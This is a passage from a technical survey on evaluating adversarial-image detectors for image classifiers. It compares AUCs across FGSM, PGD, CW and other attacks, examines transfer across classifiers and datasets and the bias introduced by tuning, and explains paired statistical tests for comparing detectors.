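On MNIST, the AUC was 0.006 higher for attacks left out of the training data than for attacks included in it. Training on fewer attacks is unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably comes from the test sets. Fidel and colleagues balanced the clean and adversarial images separately for each left-out attack, which they did not do in the first test. The difference of 0.001 on CIFAR-10 is too small to interpret, but it rules out a large average loss from leaving attacks out of training. The average could still include a badly detected attack, and the paper reports high TPRs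 at 5% FPR for most but not all attacks.

A stricter test would check whether a detector can recognise FGSM without having been trained on anything like it. The evaluator would train the detector only on DeepFool and CW, leaving out the whole family of attacks that step along the sign of the gradient, including BIM, PGD and their variants, with every distance.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran a harder test by training their detector on a single attack. Vision-language models place images and text in a common space, so that a photograph of a ship lies close to the words "a photo of a ship". The detector uses such a model to compare an image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities, and how they change when the image is slightly blurred or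 shifted, in 43 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a score.

They trained one version of the detector on each of five attacks and tested it on that same attack. They also tested the PGD version on the other four attacks, so their results fill the diagonal and the PGD row of the grid. The AUCs below are averages over three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet) and three image networks.

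| Test attack | How it relates to PGD | Trained on the test attack | Trained on PGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Includes forms of PGD | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.016 |
| MI-FGSM | Many sign steps, with momentum | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.028 |
| CW | Optimises a different objective | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.037 |
| Flow | Bends the image instead of changing brightness | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.068 |

The AUC of a detector trained on PGD drops more as the test attack becomes less like PGD. The flow attack was the easiest to detect for a detector trained on it and the hardest for one trained on PGD, so testing each detector only on the attack it was trained on would have made the flow attack seem the least concerning for an operator.

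All 36 AUCs on unseen attacks were at least 0.90, so the detector had clearly learned more than features specific to PGD. But detection at a low FPR could still get much worse. With the ViT-B/16 network on CIFAR-10, the AUC for CW fell from 0.996 to 0.904. In the normal model, that drop reduces the separation from 3.7 to 1.8 standard deviations and the TPR at 1% FPR from 92% to 31%.

MI-FGSM is an iterative attack despite its name, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran it for 10 or 20 steps. They did not test ordinary FGSM, which takes a single step, so their results don't show how well a PGD-trained detector of this kind would recognise FGSM examples.

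### Moving a detector to another classifier

*GraphRectify* measures what happens when the operator replaces the classifier. Its detector reads features from four stages of the classifier, converts each set to a vector of 128 numbers, and learns how the four vectors relate to one another in clean and attacked images. The paper compares three ways of getting a detector for the new classifier:

- Direct reuse applies the old detector to the new classifier's features without further training.
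- Retraining builds a new detector of the same design from scratch.
- Adaptation keeps the part that relates the vectors and trains only the conversion of the new features, along with a small correction guided by the old classifier's features for the same image.

The AUCs are averages over CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), four attacks, and several amounts of training data.

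| Old and new classifier | Direct reuse | Retraining | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |

On FGSM images alone, direct reuse had an AUC of 0.264, while retraining and adaptation both had 0.836. Adaptation's advantage over retraining came from the iterative attacks.

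Direct reuse clearly fails, but these AUCs are probably lower than a reused detector would get on standard FGSM images. All the test attacks, including FGSM, took the detector into account and tried to lower its score. Even if that score had nothing to do with whether an image was adversarial, an attack that lowered it would push adversarial images below clean ones, and the AUC would be under 0.5. Standard FGSM ignores the detector, so the AUC on its images could well be closer to 0.5, which would still make the detector useless.

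The MobileNetV2 figure for direct reuse is also a special case, because the network produces a different number of features at each stage. The old conversion doesn't fit, so *GraphRectify* used a random, untrained one instead. The two ResNets have the same number of features at each stage, so 0.444 and 0.311 are better examples of the results of direct reuse.

Retraining needed few images. With 1% of the training data, retraining had a higher average AUC than adaptation, 0.789 against 0.764, but with 5%, adaptation was ahead, 0.878 against 0.850. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 420 images, and detectors retrained on them had an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.888 for detectors that had all 42,000 available. The experiments used at most 2,560 images per pass through the data and five passes, so the 0.888 might have been higher with longer training. Adaptation also adds computation, because the old classifier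 has to process every image alongside the new one.

Detectors that read only the image avoid the problem of incompatible features. But the signs in an FGSM perturbation come from the new classifier's gradient, so a detector that has learned one classifier's typical sign patterns may do worse on another. The AUC needs to be measured again whether the detector reads the classifier's features or only the image.

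### Moving to another dataset

The effect of changing the dataset is harder to isolate, because a new dataset usually has different classes and so needs a new classifier. An evaluator can avoid this by using two datasets with nearly the same classes, keeping the classifier and the detector and changing only the images. STL-10, for instance, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) treats STL-10 as a close substitute for CIFAR-10, and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, as a close substitute for MNIST.

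STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so they must first be shrunk to 32 by 32. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the camera noise, which could change a detector's scores on clean images. The attack must come after the shrinking, or the averaging will weaken it.

Some detectors rely on a feature that only one dataset has. The principal-component detector relied on the black borders of MNIST digits, and no amount of MNIST training data would have revealed this.

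Testing each dataset separately can also miss differences in scores between datasets. Suppose a detector follows the normal model with d = 3 on images from one camera, and a second camera adds 2 to every score, clean or adversarial. The AUC is 0.983 for each camera alone. If half the images come from each camera, a quarter of the pairs compare an adversarial image from the first with a clean image from the second. Those pairs have a separation of only 1 and an AUC of 0.760. The pooled AUC, averaged over all four kinds of pair, is 0.93. An operator who receives images from both cameras and uses one threshold needs the pooled AUC.

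### Adversarial images used for tuning

A detector can depend on the test attack even if nobody trained it on adversarial images, because its designers often choose the settings that detect attacks best.

| Choice | How adversarial images can influence it |
|---|---|
| Layer weights | Fitted to separate clean from adversarial images |
| Settings, such as the number of brightness levels | Chosen for the highest detection rate on attacked images |
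| Version of the network saved during training | Chosen for the highest AUC on attacked validation images |
| Which detectors to combine | Chosen by how well each combination catches attacks |
| Threshold | Chosen for the highest accuracy, which affects the TPR but not the AUC |

For example, if the evaluator fits new layer weights for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on each attack, every reported AUC is on the diagonal of the grid, where the training and test attacks are the same. Fitting the weights once, on FGSM, and keeping them for all the other attacks would instead give the row of AUCs for a detector trained on FGSM.

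Tuning can make a comparison as unfair as training can. Suppose a detector has two settings. Setting A has an AUC of 0.95 on FGSM and 0.70 on DeepFool, while setting B has 0.80 on FGSM and 0.90 on DeepFool. Reporting the best setting for each attack gives AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90, but neither setting achieves both.

Feldsar and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their own detectors train simple models, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, to imitate the classifier, and flag an image when the simple models and the classifier disagree or when a simple model has low confidence. They trained the simple models and set the thresholds using only clean images, but used adversarial images to choose among the 31 possible combinations of five simple models. They used the same adversarial images to choose the settings for feature squeezing and *MagNet*.

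At first, these tuning images came from all the attacks in the test. Feldsar and colleagues call this an upper bound, since it assumes that the defender knows which attacks will be used. They then repeated the tuning with images from one attack at a time and tested on all the attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, *MagNet* detected 100% of BIM images after tuning on BIM and none after tuning on DeepFool. *MagNet* therefore counts as a clean-only detector only if nobody used attacks to choose its settings.

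Tuning on FGSM had mixed effects. On MNIST, the detector that looks for unsure predictions caught few BIM and PGD images after tuning on FGSM, CW, DeepFool or the saliency-map attack JSMA, which changes a few chosen pixels. Another version, which measures how far the simple models' predictions are from the classifier's, flagged 9.2% of clean images after tuning on FGSM or CW, above its intended FPR of 5%. Feature squeezing and MagNet gave the same results on MNIST for most choices of tuning attack. On CIFAR-10, every method's results depended on the tuning attack.

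The summary measure in these experiments hides some of the damage. It is a weighted harmonic mean of the detection rate D on successful attacks and the share C of clean images that pass, both in percent:

h = 3.25 × D × C / (2.25 × D + C).

A detector that catches only 65% of attacks still gets h ≈ 85 if it passes 98% of clean images. On MNIST, h never fell below 84.67 for the detector that looks for unsure predictions, because its low FPR made up for the BIM and PGD images it missed. Even by this measure, feature squeezing on Fashion-MNIST dropped from a best score of 82 to 39 when it was tuned on CW.

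Feldsar and colleagues also include a version with no adversarial tuning, in which they use one support vector machine, a simple classifier, instead of choosing a combination. Other evaluations could easily do the same. A default fixed in advance gives a lower bound, tuning on the test attacks gives an upper bound, and the gap between them shows how much knowing the attack helps.

### Detectors fitted only on clean images

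Out-of-distribution detectors come close to a pure clean-only design. They are meant to detect images unlike the classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a plant given to a classifier of vehicles, so their designers mostly had no attack in mind. Post-hoc versions work with a finished classifier without retraining it.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the detectors' AUCs for FGSM ranged from 0.530 to 0.844, and half were above 0.80. The table shows five of the 16.

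| Detector | What it measures | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| RMDS | Mahalanobis distance relative to all the training data | 0.807 | 0.827 |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training images | 0.821 | 0.692 |
| MSP | Highest class probability | 0.811 | 0.436 |
| GRAM | Correlations between features | 0.565 | 0.225 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 0.792 is well below the 0.994 that Osakabe and colleagues reported for a Mahalanobis detector, also on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. They trained theirs with adversarial copies of 8,000 images. The two studies used different classifiers and may have used different layers, so the gap of 0.20 doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training data. But it is large enough that an AUC for "the Mahalanobis detector" means little unless the paper says how the detector was fitted.

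A clean-only detector has one row in the grid, because the choice of training attack can't affect it. Its AUC can still vary widely across columns. Of the 16 detectors, 14 had a lower AUC on PGD than on FGSM, and 11 fell below 0.5. For scores based on the classifier's confidence, this is probably because PGD takes many steps and ends with the classifier assigning very high confidence to the wrong class, so the detector scores the image as more normal than a clean one.

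The order can also reverse, with a detector scoring higher on PGD images than on FGSM images. On the full ImageNet task, with a ResNet-50 classifier and ε = 4/255, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.9995 on PGD images and 0.529 on FGSM images. The detector wasn't trained on any attack, so the choice of training attack can't explain the difference. Failed attacks can't explain most of it either, because 93% of Lorenz and colleagues' FGSM images fooled the classifier.

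## Comparing two detectors on equal terms

One paper reports an AUC of 0.97 for its detector on FGSM images, and another reports 0.94 for a different detector. If each used 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so random variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the gap. But the papers may have used different classifiers, attacks and scoring rules, and any of these can change an AUC by more than 0.03.

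Suppose the second paper counted every perturbed image as a positive, FGSM succeeded 80% of the time, and the detector had an AUC of 0.80 on the failures. By the mixture rule, the detector's AUC on the successes is 0.975. If the first paper counted only successes, the detector with the lower published AUC has a slightly higher AUC on the successes.

### What has to match

| What differs | Which way it usually pushes the AUC |
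|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Either way, because they change how often FGSM succeeds and what the internal features look like |
| Source images | Up for larger images, and for MNIST's black backgrounds, if the detector reads noise |
| Clean images | Up if the evaluator leaves out those that the classifier gets wrong |
| ε and its scale | Up with a larger ε if the detector reads noise, but often down if it tests whether the prediction is stable |
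| FGSM variant | Down for a random start or an L2 step, which change the image less at the same ε |
| File handling | Up if only the adversarial images have unrounded pixel values |
| Which positives count | Up for successes only, if the detector compares features with the predicted class |
| Detector's training attack | Up if it is the same as the test attack |
| Tuning effort | Up with more settings tried, most of all if the test attack guided the choice |
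| Computing cost | Usually up with more computation per image |

Some of these effects are far larger than 0.03. For instance, the Mahalanobis AUCs in the previous section were 0.994 with adversarial training images and 0.792 without them.

Tuning is hard to equalise because researchers know their own method better than the baseline. Suppose a detector's settings produce true AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Trying 20 settings and correctly picking the best gains about 0.019 over a typical setting, while a baseline that is run only at its defaults gains nothing. A fair comparison gives both detectors the same number of trials on the same validation images.

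A fair comparison needs a limit on computation, chosen in advance. Dropout uncertainty takes 50 passes through the network for each image, and a faster detector could use that time to average the scores of several separately trained copies. An operator who has time for only five passes per image should compare only detectors that need five or fewer. If there is no limit, the evaluator can report each detector's time per image next to its AUC.

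The surest way to match everything else is to rerun both detectors on the same set of images, made with the same classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues did this with eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, using attacks with full, partial and no knowledge of the classifier. They point out that earlier surveys had compared detectors without running them, and that a well-known experimental study of ten detectors had tried to break them rather than compare their performance. They also released their testing code, which is designed to let others add new detectors. Their detection rate is measured at one threshold per detector, so comparing AUCs requires the detectors' underlying scores.

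### A paired test for two AUCs

When two detectors score the same images, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together from one test set to another, because an unusual photograph can cause errors in both. A paired test accounts for this, so it is usually much more sensitive than comparing AUCs from two separate test sets.

The DeLong method extends from one AUC to two by using per-image differences. For each image, the evaluator computes the share of opposite-class images that detector A ranks correctly against it, does the same for detector B, and takes the difference.

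Detector A is the one from the earlier eight-image example, with an AUC of 0.8125. In this example, detector B gives the same four clean images scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and their adversarial copies 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.55. Its AUC is 11/16, or 0.6875.

| Source image | Adversarial copy's share, A and B | Difference | Clean image's share, A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
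| 2 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns of differences average 0.125, which is the gap between the AUCs. Each column has a variance of 0.0208, so

SE = √(0.0208/4 + 0.0208/4) ≈ 0.10,

and the test statistic is 0.125/0.10, or about 1.2. It would have to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. If the detectors had scored separate sets of images, the standard error would have been 0.28. Four images are far too few for the normal approximation behind this test, but the arithmetic is the same for 10,000.

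Like the version for one AUC, this calculation does not account for the link between each adversarial image and its original. If every source image appears once in each class, the evaluator can correct for this by adding the two differences for each source image and dividing the variance of the sums by the number of source images. In this example, the sums are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which happen to give the same standard error.

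The paired bootstrap is easier when some source images have no successful attack and others have several copies. It works as before, except that each time you draw a source image, you take its scores from both detectors. Each round gives two AUCs and their difference, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The same loop can compare TPRs at 1% FPR, as long as each round also redraws the clean images that set the thresholds.

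Both tests require a score for every image, so the published figures of 0.97 and 0.94 are not enough to run them. If a paper releases its images and its detector's scores, later researchers can make a paired comparison.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Suppose detectors A and B have AUCs of 0.950 and 0.940 on the same 1,000 source images. Their 95% intervals are about 0.940 to 0.960 and 0.929 to 0.951. These intervals overlap by about half, but that does not show that the detectors are equally good.

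The standard error of the difference depends on how strongly the two estimates are correlated. If s₁ and s₂ are the separate standard errors and r is the correlation,

SE² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂.

With r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0034, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.017. Detector A is better, even though the separate intervals overlap.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the AUCs differ, even when r is 0. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the AUCs are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference between independent estimates is already significant at 2.8 standard errors. Intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference, because the standard error of the difference can't exceed s₁ + s₂.

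### Retraining and repeated comparisons

A paired test compares two finished detectors, so a claim that one method is better also needs several training runs of each. Suppose the five runs of method A from the earlier example have AUCs of 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98, and five runs of method B have 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, all on the same test images. The means differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.012. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.01 to 0.05, so the experiment doesn't show that A is the better method. A paper that compared only the best runs would report 0.98 against 0.95. Picking the best of five runs adds about 0.026 to the expected AUC of a method that varies as much as A does, so comparing the best run of a new method with a single run of the baseline would be enough to produce most of a 0.03 gap.

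Part of this variation may come from the classifier. An evaluator can remove that part by training several classifiers, fitting both detectors to each one, and comparing the detectors within each classifier.

Running many tests makes it likely that some differences will be significant by chance. Ten detectors make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Likewise, if two equally good detectors are compared on 20 independent attack settings, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%.

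Holm's procedure corrects for this. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That comparison and the remaining ones are not significant. For p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The smallest passes and 0.02 fails, so only one comparison is significant, although all four p-values are below 0.05. It also helps to choose the main comparison before running anything, for example AUC on successful FGSM attacks at 8/255, and to treat the rest as exploratory.

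### Averages and worst cases

A detector with AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 on three attacks averages 0.86, so it ranks above one with 0.85 on all three when detectors are ranked by average. But an attacker who tries all three attacks will soon settle on the one where the first detector's AUC is 0.60, and the second detector is far better against that attacker.

The average also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. Adding two attacks similar to the easy ones, on which the uneven detector also scores 0.99, raises its average to 0.91 without improving its lowest score. FGSM, BIM and PGD are similar enough to inflate an average like this. The mix of attacks can also determine which detector ranks first, because feature squeezing can beat a rival on FGSM images but lose to the same rival on Carlini-Wagner images.

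Adding attacks can lower the minimum AUC but never raise it, so minimums over different sets of attacks aren't comparable. The minimum also tends to be too low when the AUCs are noisy, because the lowest AUC is often one that sampling error pushed down. Publishing the AUC for every attack, along with the mean and the minimum, lets readers judge both summaries.

### Counting an image only if every attack on it is caught

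Granese and colleagues apply a worst case to each image. They attack an image in several ways, discard the attempts that don't fool the classifier, and count the image as detected only if the detector catches every attempt that remains. This amounts to giving the image the lowest score among its successful attacks. If three successful attacks on one image score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its joint score is 0.3. (Their printed formula for a true positive also requires every attack to succeed, but their explanation of the method drops the failures.)

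They vary the attacks mainly by changing what the attacker maximises:

- Cross-entropy is the usual loss.
- KL divergence and Fisher-Rao distance both measure how far the class probabilities have moved from those for the clean image.
- Gini impurity is high when the classifier is unsure.

The attack objective affected the accuracy of small detectors trained on synthetic two-dimensional points. Attacks that maximised cross-entropy pushed points into the other class's region, while attacks that maximised Gini impurity left them near the boundary between the classes. A detector trained on the cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on them and 62% accurate on the Gini attacks. One trained on the Gini attacks was 87% accurate on them and 63% accurate on the cross-entropy attacks.

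The main experiments grouped attacks by distance and ε. Most of the L∞ groups contain FGSM, BIM and PGD, each with four objectives, for a total of 12 attacks per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03125, an average of 8.28 of these succeeded per image. Because FGSM is always grouped with other attacks, the results measure how well a detector handles them together and don't include an AUC for FGSM alone.

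The three supervised detectors all had the same training attack, L∞ PGD at ε = 0.03125. The other two used only clean images. The joint results, averaged over the groups, were:

| Detector | Training | AUC, MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | Supervised | 0.907 | 0.718 | 66% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | Supervised | 0.515 | 0.530 | 95% |
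| LID | Supervised | 0.854 | 0.640 | 82% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean-only | 0.728 | 0.664 | 74% |
| *MagNet* | Clean-only | 0.934 | 0.646 | 70% |

*MagNet* ranks highest on MNIST but third on CIFAR-10, so comparing the detectors on MNIST alone would have given a different winner than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, every detector flags at least 66% of clean images when it catches 95% of the attacked ones, which would make all five useless at that setting.

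Natural scene statistics ranks highest on CIFAR-10 partly because the average gives equal weight to the L1, L2 and L∞ groups of attacks and to a fourth group, whose only attack rotates and shifts the image. The detector has an AUC of 0.885 on that attack. Without it, the detector's average falls to 0.663, below feature squeezing's 0.677.

Granese and colleagues conclude that most supervised and clean-only detectors perform comparably under joint scoring, with natural scene statistics as the exception. The CIFAR-10 averages roughly fit this conclusion. But the paper gives no confidence intervals or paired tests, so small differences, such as 0.646 versus 0.640, are not enough to rank the detectors.

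### How much joint scoring lowers the AUC

The table shows the average AUCs for the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The single-objective columns already combine FGSM, BIM and PGD, so the lower AUCs in the joint column come from adding the other three objectives.

| Detector | Cross-entropy only | Hardest single objective | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 0.769 | 0.737 | 0.719 |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 0.648 | 0.537 | 0.368 |
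| LID | 0.757 | 0.713 | 0.538 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| *MagNet* | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.780 |

Four of the five detectors score within 0.062 of one another with cross-entropy alone, but the same four span 0.253 under joint scoring. *MagNet* loses almost nothing, which suggests that it also detects the images it catches under the hardest objective when they are attacked under the others. LID loses much more than its score on its hardest single objective would suggest, so it probably misses different images under different objectives.

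LID and feature squeezing show how much a ranking can depend on the summary. These are their AUCs under L1 PGD at ε = 40 on CIFAR-10:

| | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.990 | 0.846 |
| KL divergence | 0.990 | 0.850 |
| Gini impurity | 0.714 | 0.933 |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 0.990 | 0.838 |
| Mean of the four | 0.921 | 0.867 |
| Lowest of the four | 0.714 | 0.838 |
| Joint | 0.746 | 0.549 |

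Feature squeezing has the higher mean AUC, LID has the higher lowest AUC, and feature squeezing does better under joint scoring. The lowest AUC is the right summary for an attacker who picks one objective and uses it on every image. Joint scoring suits an attacker who can prepare several versions of each image and has some way to learn which one evades detection. This attacker is more powerful, so joint scoring may be too pessimistic for an operator who blocks clients after a few detected attempts.

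Feature squeezing's joint AUC of 0.746 is higher than its 0.714 on Gini attacks, even though the joint rule is stricter. Granese and colleagues explain that the sets of positives differ. If only the Gini attack fails on an image, that image is left out of the Gini results but stays in the joint results, where it counts as detected if the detector catches the three attacks that succeeded. Such images can raise the joint AUC. An evaluator can avoid the problem by also reporting results for the images on which the attacks succeed with every objective. There, the joint AUC can't exceed the AUC for any single objective.

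### Joint AUCs below 0.5

Several joint AUCs are below 0.5, which can still be better than chance because joint scoring lowers the baseline. If a useless detector gave every image an independent random score, the lowest of k adversarial scores would exceed a random clean score with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 0.25 for three successful attacks and 0.1 for nine. Real scores for several attacks on one image are usually correlated, so a useless detector's joint AUC would be between 1/(k + 1) and 0.5.

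At ε = 0.03125, the kernel-density detector had a joint AUC of 0.292 on CIFAR-10, with about eight successful attacks per image. Granese and colleagues call the detector worse than random in most settings, but a random detector could easily score below 0.292 under this rule. Joint AUCs are also hard to compare between groups because the number of attacks per image differs, from at most four in the L1 groups to 12 or 13 in the L∞ groups.

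The lowest AUC in the study reflects a real failure. Natural scene statistics had a joint AUC of 0.094 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.125, compared with 0.960 at ε = 0.0625 and 0.973 at ε = 0.25. The number of attacks can't explain this, because the AUC was also 0.094 for each objective separately, where only two or three attacks per image succeeded. The ε = 0.125 group is the only CIFAR-10 group that includes Square Attack, which searches at random for a harmful change without using gradients. The detector must give most of those images lower scores than clean ones. The average AUC across the L∞ groups is a respectable 0.719, which hides this failure.

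### When every detector scores near 1

Good and mediocre detectors can both reach an AUC close to 1 on easy test images. This ceiling effect is common with FGSM. For example, Lorenz's four detectors all scored at least 0.989 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

When two detectors both have AUCs close to 1, a small difference between them can be important and still be impossible to measure. A detector with an AUC of 0.999 misorders half as many pairs as one with 0.998. In the normal model, it detects 90% of attacks at 0.1% FPR, compared with 84%. But 300 clean and 300 adversarial images form 90,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.001 is only 90 pairs. One unusual clean photograph can produce that gap if it outscores 90 more adversarial images under one detector than under the other.

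When two detectors tie at ε = 8/255, more test images or a smaller ε can help tell them apart. An evaluator can use validation images to find an ε at which the weaker detector's AUC is around 0.9, then compare the detectors at both that ε and 8/255. The ranking at the smaller ε may not hold at 8/255, so it does not break the tie there.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a variant of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector with the original and with LID on FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool images. The variant gives each class its own covariance matrix and estimates these matrices in a way that resists corrupted data, for example by keeping only the subset of clean images whose features vary least. A ceiling may affect this comparison.

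Zhang and colleagues report that their detector matches or exceeds the baselines in simpler settings, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10. It does worse than the original Mahalanobis detector in harder settings, such as CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. They suggest that covariance estimates become unstable when there are many classes and features.

The FGSM results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state ε and shows the AUCs only as colours in a heatmap. "Matches or exceeds" could describe a real improvement if the Mahalanobis baseline's AUC was closer to 0.8, but it would mean little if the baseline was close to the 0.994 that Osakabe and colleagues measured, since no detector could then have beaten it by more than about 0.006. The loss on the harder images is more informative because the detectors performed differently on them.

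A fair comparison also depends on which network supplies each detector's features. Zhang and colleagues made most of their attacks on ResNet and DenseNet classifiers but took their detector's features from a ResNet. Their detector was therefore tested on transferred attacks when the images were made on a DenseNet. To judge the comparison, a reader would need to know whether the baselines used the same ResNet features or those of the network under attack.

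### A table to fill in

The table below can be used to plan a comparison or check a published one. Anything a paper leaves out should be entered as "not stated". If the two detectors differ in any row from the classifier down to the positives, their AUCs also reflect that difference, and both detectors should be rerun on the same images.

| Item | What to record | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
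| Classifier | Architecture, weights file, clean accuracy, any adversarial training | | |
| Source images | Dataset, size in pixels, number, how chosen | | |
| Clean images | All, or only those classified correctly | | |
| Attack | FGSM variant, label used, clipping, rounding, library version | | |
| ε | Value and scale, such as 8/255 on 0 to 1 | | |
| Success rate | Share of correctly classified images fooled | | |
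| Positives | All perturbed images, or successes only | | |
| Training data | Clean-only, or the attack and ε used | | |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried, and on which images | | |
| Cost | Time or network passes per image | | |
| AUC | For successes and failures separately, with intervals | | |
| Low false alarms | TPR at 1% FPR, threshold set on separate clean images | | |
| Other attacks | AUC for each, the mean and the lowest | | |
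| Training runs | Number, mean and standard deviation of the AUC | | |
| Difference | A minus B on the same images, with a paired interval | | |
| Comparisons | How many the study made, and the correction used | | |

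## What an FGSM score says about other attacks and informed attackers

An AUC on standard FGSM images measures how well a detector handles one attack by someone who ignores the detector. Papers often go further and claim that a detector catches adversarial images in general, which requires results on other attacks, or that it protects a classifier from attackers, which requires results against informed attackers.

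### High scores on FGSM, lower scores on a stronger attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven early papers. They reproduced several detectors' good results on FGSM and on the saliency-map attack JSMA, then tried their own CW attack. In all of these tests, the attacker was unaware of the detector.

| Detector | Images | FGSM and JSMA | CW |
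|---|---|---|---|
| Second network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 99% caught | 81% caught at 28% FPR |
| Second network on the pixels, or an extra class in the classifier | MNIST | Nearly 100% accuracy | 98% to 98.5% caught |
| The same two designs | CIFAR-10 | – | 70% caught at 40% FPR |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 96% caught at under 1% FPR | 75% caught |
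| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | – | 95% caught |

In the normal model, catching 81% of attacks at 28% FPR corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85, and the same detector would catch only about 19% at 1% FPR. The 99% for simple attacks is given without an FPR, so we can't calculate how far the AUC fell. But the detector's results on FGSM didn't indicate that its FPR would reach 28%.

A mismatch between training and test attacks probably doesn't explain the drop. Carlini and Wagner trained the detectors in the second and third rows on CW images before testing them on CW, and they seem to have done the same with the detector of Metzen and colleagues. They found this last detector very hard to train, and 81% was their best attempt, so someone else might do better.

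The size of the change is a more likely reason. CW minimizes the Euclidean length of the change needed to fool a classifier, and that length averaged 0.169 against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. If pixel values span a range of 1, FGSM changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.22 at 1/255 and by 1.74 at the usual 8/255, about ten times the CW average. A detector that responds to the amount of change could catch nearly all of the FGSM images and miss many of the CW ones.

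Some detectors did not do much worse on CW. On MNIST, the second networks lost only a point or two. Dropout uncertainty caught more CW images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Kernel density also worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the CW images had a higher density than their originals, so the attack usually moved the score in the wrong direction. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against an attacker unaware of them than their papers had suggested.

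An informed attacker could evade all ten, although dropout uncertainty forced that attacker to change the images considerably more.

### FGSM is sometimes the harder case

These results could suggest that FGSM is always the easy case, so that an FGSM AUC is at least an upper limit on the AUC for other attacks. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report a counterexample. Their detector measures whether an image depends on the same parts of the classifier as a set of trusted clean images:

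1. Move the classifier's weights in small, partly random steps around their trained values, which gives about 2,000 slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. Record the loss of each image under every version, using the original classifier's prediction as the label.
3. Correlate the losses of each test image with those of the trusted images.

If the network relies on its response to wings to classify two airplane photographs, a step that disturbs this response should raise the loss on both. The network may label an attacked cat image "airplane" for some other reason, so its loss should follow theirs less closely. To detect adversarial images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues place all test and trusted images on a map where strongly correlated images lie close together. Each test image's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images.

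With a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUCs were:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.880 |
| Square Attack | 0.888 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| PGD | 0.982 |

In the normal model, the detector would catch 25% of FGSM images and 74% of PGD images at a 1% false positive rate. An evaluator who tested only FGSM would have underestimated this detector.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on adversarial images preliminary, and they give neither ε nor the success rates. FGSM usually fails more often than PGD, which could explain some of the gap if failed attacks count as positives. For example, if 60% of attacks succeeded and the AUC was 0.98 on successes and 0.73 on failures, the overall AUC would be 0.88. The map also needs all the test images at once. Attacked images may cluster on it, which would make them easier to separate, but an operator who has to judge each image as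 it arrives would lose this advantage.

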